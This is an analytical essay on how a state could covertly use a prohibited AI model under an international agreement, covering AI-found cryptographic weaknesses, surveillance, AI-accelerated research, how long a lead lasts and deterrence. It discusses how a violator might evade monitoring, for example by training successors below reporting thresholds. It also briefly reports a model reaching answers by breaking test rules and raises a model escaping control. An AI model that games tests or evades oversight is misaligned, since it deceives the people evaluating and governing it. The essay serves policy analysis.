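In 2026, AI developers repeatedly used models unavailable to the public to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures. The other speeds up an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither affects systems in use. The model finished the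 work on HAWK in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

In early November, Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an outdated form of a cryptographic system that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. One gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring keys in bulk. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026) reports that AI agents guided by human experts found both weaknesses within weeks.

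Anthropic published its next results on 30 November. They concern lattices, the mathematical basis of several new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the results came from unreleased Claude models. The main result is a quantum attack for which the computation needed grows much more slowly than expected as the keys get longer. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, concludes that at the key sizes in the American standards, the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far from feasible. The panel expects the attack to improve.

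The most valuable findings are probably the unpublished ones. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the American government and restricted access to the findings. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies didn't say whether both had found the same weaknesses.

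Discussions with the government had begun in the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The companies, including Google to a lesser extent, told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, that they were progressing much faster than expected. They hadn't broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

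Codebreaking has two stages, finding a weakness and using it to recover keys, and they may need very different amounts of hardware. If a single copy of the model did the 60 hours of work on HAWK, a cluster of sixteen H100s, which can handle 17 requests at once, could run 17 such projects in parallel. If a thousand copies shared the work, the same cluster would need about five months for one project. It isn't clear from Anthropic's published summary which is closer to what happened. Recovering keys could take a great deal of computation but no longer needs the model. Other states might therefore stop a violator from reading messages by taking away its large clusters, even after its model had worked out how to read them, but they would also have to watch its ordinary supercomputers.

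Outsiders would have little to notice at either stage. A state can decrypt recorded messages in its own building without touching the sender's network. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an NSA warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later.

Breaking into computers is more visible, because the intruder leaves traces on someone else's machines, but the possible gain is still large. In September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that it would at first give only trusted testers the strongest abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). For a while, a small group had tools that everyone else lacked. A violator would have the same advantage, with no duty to warn the owners of vulnerable software. A few hidden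 chips might be enough to find a valuable flaw, but attacking thousands of different networks would take many more.

### How use and disclosure destroy a secret

A secret flaw is worth most to a violator while nobody else knows about it. Each time the violator uses it, the victim may discover how the intruder got in, and the software's maker can then close the flaw for everyone. Other researchers may also find it independently. If the violator carries out u break-ins a day, each with a chance q of exposing the flaw, and r is the daily chance that someone else finds it, then the expected number of break-ins before the flaw is closed is roughly

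u ÷ (r + u × q).

The table assumes that one break-in in a hundred exposes the flaw and that others would need two years on average to find it themselves.

| Break-ins per day | Expected total | Average time until the flaw is closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 42 | 14 months |
| 1 | 88 | 3 months |
| 10 | 99 | 10 days |

Using the flaw a hundred times as fast only slightly more than doubles the total number of victims. Taking away most of the violator's chips might therefore barely reduce that number, though it would give victims longer to react. The formula fails if the violator attacks everyone at once, before any victim can raise the alarm. Such an attack would expose the flaw within a day, so the violator would probably save it for a war.

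Quiet decryption suits a hidden model better than break-ins do. If reading a message never exposed the method, a violator that read ten valuable messages a day would read 7,300 before someone else found the weakness, compared with 99 break-ins at the same pace. But the violator risks exposing the method when it acts on what it has read. When the Allies could read German naval messages in the Second World War, they sometimes sent a reconnaissance plane to a convoy they already knew about before attacking it, so that the Germans would think the plane had found it.

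Disclosure can also destroy a secret that nobody has used. On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to move to new encryption faster, without saying what the weaknesses were. Any foreign state that already knew about them then had less time to use them. But every other state learned from the warning that there were weaknesses to find. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, publicly advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main older systems, was affected. New encryption protects only future messages, so a secret method of breaking the older encryption would keep much of its value for messages the violator had already recorded.

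The American government has also tried to limit how many people make such discoveries. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to sources in a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Anthropic's work has been on hold since October and Google's since November. VandeHei is less sure that all the companies complied, and the joint statement mentions no pause. The NSA is also considering security clearances for sensitive work and a right to see significant findings first. Some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the research and complete it.

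Critics doubt this can work. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research themselves. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, also opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country.

If they are right, a violator couldn't count on keeping a discovery to itself for long under today's conditions. It could keep one longer under an agreement that everyone else obeyed, because other countries would lack models strong enough to find the same weakness, so r in the formula would fall. This is a reason to keep testing existing cryptography with the models that an agreement permits.

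### Intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies collect far more than their staff can read. A model can translate intercepted messages, connect names across sources and pick out the few items an analyst should read. Lawful models can already do much of this, so the prohibited model's advantage is limited to better judgement, such as recognising that two dull messages together reveal a troop movement. There is no public evidence of how valuable that advantage is.

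A state would need little hardware to monitor several thousand important people, because models read much faster than they write. Suppose the hypothetical 1 TB model uses one byte per weight. At the speed the MIRI draft assumes, it could read about 690 million tokens a day on sixteen H100s, or 1.4 million messages of 500 tokens. That would be more than enough to cover those people's communications. Monitoring a population of 100 million, each producing 10,000 tokens a day, would take about 23,000 chips. Taking away large clusters would therefore do far more to protect ordinary citizens from surveillance than to protect important targets such as foreign ministers.

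Other states might never notice this use. The agency already has the data, secure buildings and staff who are used to keeping secrets, so it can use the model without changing anything outside. A rival might eventually notice that the violator's negotiators always seemed well prepared, but the negotiators could have gotten the same information from an ordinary spy.

### Weapons and science

A hidden model could suggest new materials, design components or plan experiments, but most of these ideas have to be tested physically. A state can't know that a missile design works until engineers have built and tested the missile. The model may shorten the search for a design from years to weeks, but construction would still take years. Such gradual gains would fail Katzke and Futerman's first condition, since rivals would have time to respond.

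Generating one design could take very little hardware, as in the example of a billion tokens on sixteen chips. Simulating it might take a supercomputer, and making it in quantity would take factories. Those later steps also give outsiders most of their chances to detect the work, because they can watch test ranges, track purchases of unusual equipment and photograph new buildings.

Outsiders may also detect a secret programme when its scientists stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he concluded that they were working on a bomb. A violator that moved its best scientists into a secret programme could give itself away in the same way, but it would have less need to move them if the hidden model did much of their work.

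Biological weapons are the main exception, because they don't require test ranges or large factories. The Soviet programme showed that a state can hide this kind of work well even when thousands of people take part.

### AI research

Using a hidden model to improve AI itself could make the most difference. Some direct evidence of how much models help with this now comes from developers that use their own models before outsiders have access.

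OpenAI published the most detailed figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). In October, its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

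How much an agent speeds up research depends on more than its success rate. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person has to redo every failure from scratch. At the March rate, a researcher who delegated the task would spend 2.8 hours on it on average, which is hardly worth the trouble. At the October rate, the average would be 2.1 hours, making the researcher 1.4 times as fast. If tasks like this fill half the working week, the researcher gets only 1.17 times as much done overall. Shorter checks or partly usable failures would raise that number, and waiting for experiments to finish would lower it.

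This may help to explain why Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company attributed an unusually good result from its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. Weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if the effect was small until autumn and then grew, or if they are based on different measures. The October statement deserves somewhat more weight for the period it covers, because it rests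 on a capability index and a count of code changes.

OpenAI's spending figure allows a rough estimate of the hardware needed. At Kimi K3's price of $15 per million output tokens, $2,400 buys 160 million tokens. The table shows how many researchers a violator could support at that rate.

| Hardware | Output tokens a day | Researchers supported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 H100s | 66 million | 0.4 |
| A hundred such clusters | 6.6 billion | 41 |
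| 100,000 H100s | 410 billion | About 2,600 |

These numbers are probably too low, because part of the $2,400 pays for cheaper input tokens and part is the seller's margin. Even so, a violator with one small cluster couldn't run an AI laboratory the way OpenAI does. Money would be less of an obstacle than chips. At list prices, model use by 500 researchers working 250 days a year would cost $300 million.

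### A successor below the limit

A violator can use the hidden model to look for algorithms that reach the same ability with fewer operations, and can benefit from this research without another huge training run. The model proposes a change to the training method, writes the code and trains a very small model to see whether the change helps. Many improvements shrink as models get larger, so the team then repeats the test on somewhat larger models and keeps the changes that still help.

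Much algorithmic research needs little hardware. MIRI researchers point to early findings that developers tested about two thirds of recent algorithmic innovations with less computing power than sixteen H100s provide. About two thirds also needed fewer than 10^22 operations for their experiments. Limits on chips alone would have prevented only about a third of the innovations.

The savings accumulate. If algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, and the violator's research runs at s times that pace, then reducing the operations needed by a factor F takes

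ln F ÷ (s × ln 3) years.

Suppose the prohibited model took 10^26 operations to train. The table shows how long it would be before the violator could train an equally capable model with far fewer operations.

| Research pace compared with the historical one | 10^24 operations | 10^22 operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A quarter | 17 years | 34 years |
| The same | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| Twice | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
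| Five times | 10 months | 20 months |

If training the successor took just under 10^24 operations, it would no longer exceed the MIRI draft's limit on training. Below 10^22, the draft wouldn't require a report, and sixteen chips could finish the training in about a week. The work would still break the draft's restrictions on research, but inspectors couldn't detect that by counting operations.

The top row may be the realistic one for a secret team that gets little help from its model, because the historical pace comes from thousands of researchers around the world who read each other's papers and have plenty of chips. The state's gain depends on how much the hidden model raises s, and the evidence from OpenAI and Google DeepMind doesn't yet show a fivefold increase.

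A violator would also have difficulty testing new algorithms at scale. The MIRI draft would let monitored sites use only approved techniques in training runs above 10^22 operations, so a violator would have to run larger tests on hidden chips to avoid exposing a new algorithm. One member of the MIRI team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents might escape monitoring. These would presumably have many different owners, but a state that controlled 10,000 of them in one place could complete a 10^24-operation test in 28 hours.

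Outsiders could look for the chips and for AI researchers who had dropped out of sight, but neither search would help much once the research had succeeded. A better training method or a mathematical attack on encryption may fit in a few pages of code, or in one engineer's memory, and would survive even if other states somehow got every copy of the prohibited model deleted. A response after such a discovery can still limit how the violator uses the knowledge, but it can't erase it.

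### What secrecy costs the violator

Keeping a model hidden also limits what its owner can do with it. Only a small group can use it, so fewer people find new uses or notice its mistakes. Katzke and Futerman point out that if AI falls short of superintelligence, a state might gain an advantage by spreading it through the economy rather than by building it first. A violator can't give a secret model to its factories and hospitals. It also forgoes revenue from selling access, though that matters less to a large state than to a company.

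Poor feedback is a less obvious drawback of keeping a model hidden. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, distinguishes attacks that anyone can check from those that need expert judgement. The attack on HAWK recovers keys for a weakened version of the scheme in a few hours, so anyone can confirm it by running the code. The speed-up against AES is much harder to check. A machine-checked proof helps, but people still have to decide whether the theorem means what they think it does.

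Two weeks before publication, on 16 November, Anthropic shared its lattice results with several outside cryptographers, who distinguished the theoretical advance from the practical danger. A secret programme would have to rely on its own experts, who might be few. The NSA's proposals would create a mild version of this problem. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

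Leaks could also expose a hidden model. The American discoveries stayed secret for months, although three companies and several parts of the government knew something about them. Then, within a week, The Information, The New York Times and Reuters reported on the pauses. A state that controls its press could probably keep its model secret for longer, but foreign intelligence services could still learn about it by recruiting a source.

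A state that hides its model can offset some of the disadvantages of secrecy. It can read everything that lawful researchers publish while publishing nothing itself. Its codebreakers don't need feedback from customers, because they can see immediately whether a decrypted message is readable. If the model does the work of dozens of specialists, fewer people need to know about it, so fewer could defect.

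Secrecy reduces the benefit of a hidden model least in codebreaking and in the parts of AI research where a computer can score the result, and most in uses that depend on many people, such as raising industrial output or equipping an army. These last uses also need the most chips. A state hiding its model would do best to focus on problems whose answers are small, easy to check and valuable to a few people.

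### What lawful laboratories can show about a secret programme

The events of 2026 prove that an unreleased model can make discoveries that interest an intelligence agency, and that the public can go months without learning of them. They also suggest that governments learn of such discoveries mainly when companies choose to tell them. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A foreign government would have known less about these models than the US government did.

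But a covert state programme would have both disadvantages and advantages compared with these companies. The companies have far more chips than a violator could probably hide, and they recruit experts from all over the world. However, they reported the weaknesses they found so that people could replace the vulnerable systems, while a state could keep them secret and use them. The companies were also still competing with one another, so each had reason to expect that a rival would soon make the same discoveries.

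Anthropic's and OpenAI's public accounts are also selective. Axios reported in September that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. They had to convince investors that their businesses were sound and governments that their models were acceptably safe. The joint statement leaves out the methods and the exact dates of discovery. An analyst would want those details most, because they would show how soon after training the discoveries came and perhaps how much computation they took.

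The MIRI team has discussed a more direct test, in which an international authority would run a closely supervised project with only as many chips as a covert project might have. The author who raised the idea had mixed feelings about it, since the authority might end up building what the agreement forbids. Part of the question could be answered without new training. A laboratory could give a small team an existing model and sixteen chips, cut the team off from outside help, and see what it had found after three months.

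## How quickly the lead from a hidden model shrinks

A hidden model gives its owner an advantage only while nobody else has one as good. The best measurements of how long this advantage lasts compare open-weight models with the closed models that leading companies keep on their own servers. The comparison shows how long developers need to match a model whose weights they can't copy, although none of these developers is breaking a treaty.

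### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, into one index of general ability. In May 2026 it reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released that April, is typical. It scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 159.4.

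The top score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so a gap of 8 points should correspond to about seven months rather than four. Part of the difference probably arises because a new closed model often jumps past several possible scores at once. The margins of error are also wide. Kimi K2.6's runs from 148.4 to 159.3, although some of that error probably affects all models alike and so matters less for the gap between them.

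Tests of hacking ability show longer lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on a separate Epoch index built from hacking benchmarks. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. On a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the longer test as weaker evidence because the institute has fewer tests of that length.

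Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two other results, one on reasoning about photos of furniture assembly and one on models small enough for a consumer graphics card.

| What the researchers measured | Published | Lag behind the closed frontier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General ability | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General ability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking, on Epoch AI's index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
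| Hacking, on AISI's tests | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| General ability on consumer hardware | August 2025 | A year or less |

It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open models took to match the first leading model of each. They took 8.5 months for the reasoning models that began with OpenAI's o1, and 4.8 months for the agents that began with Claude Opus 4.5. The paper concludes that the time halves with every era. However, three eras are very few to base a trend on, and Epoch AI's average lag for general ability rose slightly.

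The leading companies follow each other more closely. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index in October 2026, behind only the joint leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* puts the United States about seven months ahead of China.

### What the indexes miss

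These lags start on the day a company releases a model, whereas a violator could use its model from the day training ends. OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after finishing its training. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Claude Mythos Preview finished training in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the public release of Fable 5. Adding 114 days to a four-month lag gives a lead of almost eight months. That somewhat overstates the lead, because followers also have their models for a while before releasing them.

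Models with similar benchmark scores may not be equally useful. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they still prefer Fable for their own work. Developers can raise a model's score by training it on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, and a model can also cheat. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 succeeded at multistage attacks when the security company Irregular tested it, but reached some correct answers in other tests by breaking the rules.

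Benchmarks can also hide a lead. Once the best models get nearly every task right, a much better model can hardly score higher. And an average over many abilities is a poor measure of a violator's lead in the one ability it cares about, such as codebreaking.

### The lead of Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented recent case of a model pulling ahead. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations in April 2026 so they could secure their software before others had a similar model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and compared the result with the linear trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5, released two weeks later, was about three months ahead of the trend.

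This lead was in building exploits, which turn a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI was less sure that the model had a lead in finding flaws. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. So a model can be half a year ahead at one part of a job and perhaps have no lead at another.

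Some early comparisons found that Mythos Preview had no lead over GPT-5.5, partly because testers had used an earlier checkpoint. That checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5 in capability, so the training that followed accounted for roughly four months of the seven-month lead. Stopping the run at that checkpoint would have removed more than half of the lead.

Other developers caught up within months, though it is hard to say exactly when. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". They meant GLM-5.3, which can also build complete exploits without help. Z.ai had released it in August (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*), so Anthropic was the only developer with this kind of ability for at most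 about four and a half months.

Barry's figure of six to seven months suggests that GLM-5.3 may still be weaker than Mythos Preview. Counting back that far from GLM-5.3's release gives January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared, though counting back from Barry's publication in October gives March or April. Anthropic sells a rival model with stronger safeguards, so it had reasons to stress how dangerous GLM-5.3 was. But both findings can be right if GLM-5.3 does the same kind of work less reliably.

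### Why leads shrink, and what secrecy prevents

Cloutier and colleagues describe a repeating cycle in which one laboratory finds a promising method and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and copy it. They can do this in several ways.

Much of the knowledge needed to train models efficiently is public. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public training recipe and public data set of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, anyone who kept up with public work could train about 44 times as efficiently in 2025 as in 2019. The runs were tiny by frontier standards and the tests were fairly easy, so the factor might differ for large models.

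Companies now treat even evidence of their progress as useful to competitors. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

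Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them, including which experiments failed. Rivals also keep buying chips. If a rival's largest training run grows fivefold a year, as frontier runs have since 2020, then even without new ideas the rival can match a run three times the size of its current largest in about eight months.

Distillation, or training a model on a rival's outputs, is probably the cheapest way to catch up. Developers send many questions to the stronger model, discard the poor answers, and fine-tune their own model on the rest. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $30,000 at Kimi K3's price. Distillation can teach a model things that reinforcement learning can't easily teach it, because reinforcement learning rewards only the successes that the weaker model produces itself. But the weaker model learns only about the subjects its developers ask about,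 and the stronger model's owner can close accounts that appear to be collecting training data.

Keeping a model internal prevents distillation completely, since outsiders can't send it questions. It also mostly stops the flow of staff and papers if the state can keep its researchers from leaving or publishing. Rivals may not know which ability is worth pursuing. But secrecy doesn't prevent them from buying chips or making the same discoveries themselves, so in an open race a hidden model would probably keep its lead longer than a public one but still lose it.

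### When everyone else has stopped

All these lags come from a race in which the followers keep working. Under an agreement, closing a four-month lag would take four months of work that the other states have forbidden themselves to do, so the lead can stay the same size for years.

Countries outside the agreement might catch up with the violator. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. If an outside country did catch up, the violator would lose its monopoly, but the states that complied would then be behind two rivals.

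A weaker agreement would let the lead shrink faster. If states limited only the size of training runs, lawful models would keep improving through better data and algorithms. At the historical pace, developers who stayed at 10^24 operations would match a violator's 10^26 model in about four years. The MIRI draft also restricts research on such improvements, for good reasons. The more effective those restrictions were, the longer a successful violator would stay ahead.

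To catch up, the other states would have to decide to resume, restart training and then close the remaining gap. Measure the violator's lead in months of progress at the pace before the agreement. The time from discovering the model to matching it is then

d + r + (g + v × (d + r)) ÷ (s − v),

where d is the time to decide, r the time to restart, and g the lead at discovery. The violator keeps improving at pace v, and the others improve at pace s once they restart, with 1 as the pace before the agreement. They catch up only if s is greater than v.

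Suppose the violator is seven months ahead, which is worth about 8 index points at the trend rate, and the others take three months to decide. With existing clusters, they need another three months to reassemble teams and prepare a run. Building a new data centre would take twelve months under the fastest current plan for a one-gigawatt site, though Epoch AI puts the usual time at about two years.

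| Violator's pace | Existing clusters, others at the old pace | Existing clusters, others at twice the old pace | New data centre, others at the old pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13 months | 9.5 months | 22 months |
| Half the old pace | 26 months | 13 months | 44 months |
| The old pace | Never | 19 months | Never |

If the others wait six months before resuming development at the old pace, a violator with a seven-month lead stays ahead for thirteen months, even if it has stopped improving its model. If the violator continues at half the old pace, each month the others spend deciding whether to resume adds two months to the time it stays ahead.

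There is some precedent for restarting at twice the old pace. In 2026 OpenAI's pre-training improved very quickly after slow progress. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of chips available. States leaving a pause could benefit in the same way. Anthropic has warned that developers under a limit on pre-training could use the wait to find better training methods, as Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. But under the MIRI draft's limits on research, states would have much less new research to apply, and many of their researchers would have moved to other work.

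### Resuming development as a response

If the other states resumed development, they could build an equally good model and use it to look for the weaknesses the violator has found. A state that worries mainly about the balance of power would regard matching the violator as a success. But Scher and colleagues think that a dangerous model could escape anyone's control, so for them it would mean two developers racing towards the same catastrophe.

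It would also put heavy strain on the agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how earlier treaties ended. None of the treaties it covers includes conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a single state can leave, often by citing "extraordinary events" and giving notice.

Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement, so that the signatories have time to stay ahead if a country outside it buys chips and starts to build a data centre. But if a hidden model already exists, the signatories are behind from the start. In the table's case where the violator improves at half the old pace, four months' notice before the restart would lengthen the catch-up from 26 months to 34. The twelve months in the MIRI draft would lengthen it to 50, and giving up clusters, as a departing state has to, would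 add more time.

A state that felt cheated might not wait. International law allows states to suspend a treaty in some cases after a serious breach by another party. Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty, accusing the United States of not complying, and the treaty has since expired. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was more fragile, because notice from one member ended it for all. Japan gave that notice after several members had broken the treaty's limits, at least in spirit. By contrast, the Non-Proliferation Treaty survived North Korea's departure, which many members still don't recognise. An AI agreement built around the United States and China would be closer to the naval treaty, because neither country would be likely to stay bound while the other trained freely.

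The signatories could instead raise the training limit without abolishing it. Finke calls a rule for doing so a relaxation condition. After a confirmed violation, they might allow one jointly supervised project to train a model as good as the violator's while the old limit stayed in force for everyone else. This would preserve more of the agreement than separate national programmes would. But Finke rates a global project low on both precedent and respect for sovereignty, and the signatories would lose months if they began negotiating one only after the violation. The signatories could agree on its site, staff and maximum size in advance, but having a project ready would also tempt them to start it.

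Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet whatever condition would relax the limits on AI development. If that condition were a confirmed hidden model, they would have an interest in treating weak intelligence reports as proof. Resuming development on a false alarm would mean abandoning the agreement in order to catch up with a model that didn't exist. The standard of proof for resuming should therefore probably be higher than for a reversible measure such as extra inspections.

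### Whether the lead could grow instead

The table assumes that the violator's pace stays constant. If a prohibited model speeds up research on its successor, that pace could rise while the others are still deciding.

The most striking evidence concerns pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before any reinforcement learning. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. On a logarithmic scale, the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, about seven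 times as fast.

These figures don't show that AI caused the change. If gw is right, OpenAI was mostly catching up on delayed work. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, and notes that the test sample was small. Loss is also an incomplete guide to ability. Lorica points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. General capability indexes also don't show the sudden break of 2026. METR hypothesized in December that the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

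METR's assessment of Anthropic is more direct evidence. As Lorica (2026) summarises it in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the assessors spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current speed-up to AI. The estimated speed-up factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models.

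*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024, gives a rival explanation. OpenAI's rate of progress doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have been getting the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. If so, AI contributed less than METR thinks, and the method took about a year to spread between two companies that could study each other's products. A method that a violator kept secret might take longer to spread.

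If METR's central estimate is right and a violator doubles its pace, a seven-month lead would grow to nineteen months while the others spent six months deciding and restarting. To catch up at all, they would then have to work more than twice as fast as they did before the agreement. But they would also have help from AI, because the models that assisted Anthropic already exist and the MIRI draft would let states keep using models that predate it. Nobody has measured the violator's real advantage, which is the extra speed it gets from the prohibited model compared with the best lawful one.

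A shortage of chips could also hold the violator back. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that extra AI labour has roughly doubled the pace of progress without a shortage of computing power for experiments, but thinks one could still slow progress later. Some new methods may also appear only in very large training runs. Anthropic had the equivalent of more than a million H100s at the end of 2025, so a violator with a few thousand hidden chips would probably hit both limits much sooner. Other states that deny it large clusters would therefore also give themselves more time to decide whether to resume.

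## Deterring the use of a model that already exists

While the violator stays ahead, other states can still try to influence how it uses its model. They would let it keep the weights, which they can't reliably take away, and threaten to respond if it uses the model in particular ways.

Deterrence can work in two ways, according to Defense Priorities (2025), an American think tank. Deterrence by denial means persuading a state that its attempt would fail. Deterrence by punishment means threatening harm, such as sanctions or airstrikes, that would outweigh the benefit even if the attempt succeeded. For example, a government can try to deter a cyberattack on its power grid by securing the grid (denial) or by threatening sanctions in response to a blackout (punishment).

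### How large a threat has to be

A threat of punishment can deter an act only if

p × P > G,

where G is what the violator gains from the act, p the chance that other states identify it as responsible, and P the penalty they then impose. If the gain is worth 10 and the chance of identification is one in five, the penalty must exceed 50. Repeating the act doesn't help a violator that has to stop once it is caught. On average it would act five times, counting the time that exposed it, and gain 50 in total.

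Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, applies the same reasoning to a safety pact. Perfect verification is impossible, so the aim should be to make cheating detectable and its consequences severe enough that complying is the rational choice.

Deterrence depends on how the violator estimates these quantities, and other states can only guess at its estimates. If it thinks there is only an even chance that they will carry out the threat, the penalty has to exceed 100. Mistaken accusations also weaken deterrence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that other states would punish the violator for someone else's attack even if it did not attack. Attacking then raises its risk of punishment by only 15 percentage points, so the penalty must exceed 67.

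If other states impose every sanction they have as soon as they discover the model, the violator gains nothing by not using it. Suppose all the available sanctions together would do the violator 60 units of harm, and it has a one-in-five chance of being identified if it uses the model. If other states use 40 units to punish the training run, the remaining 20 deter only uses that would benefit the violator by less than 4 units. Holding back all 60 would deter uses that benefit it by up to 12, but the training would then go unpunished, and other states might copy the violator.

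Rewards can replace part of the penalty needed to deter a state from using the model. If the state would lose a benefit worth 20 when caught, the penalty needed falls from 50 to 30. Miles Brundage, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), suggests early access to commercial AI products as one such benefit. A threat to withdraw that access would also be more believable than a threat to bomb a data centre.

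### The proposal to deter by sabotage

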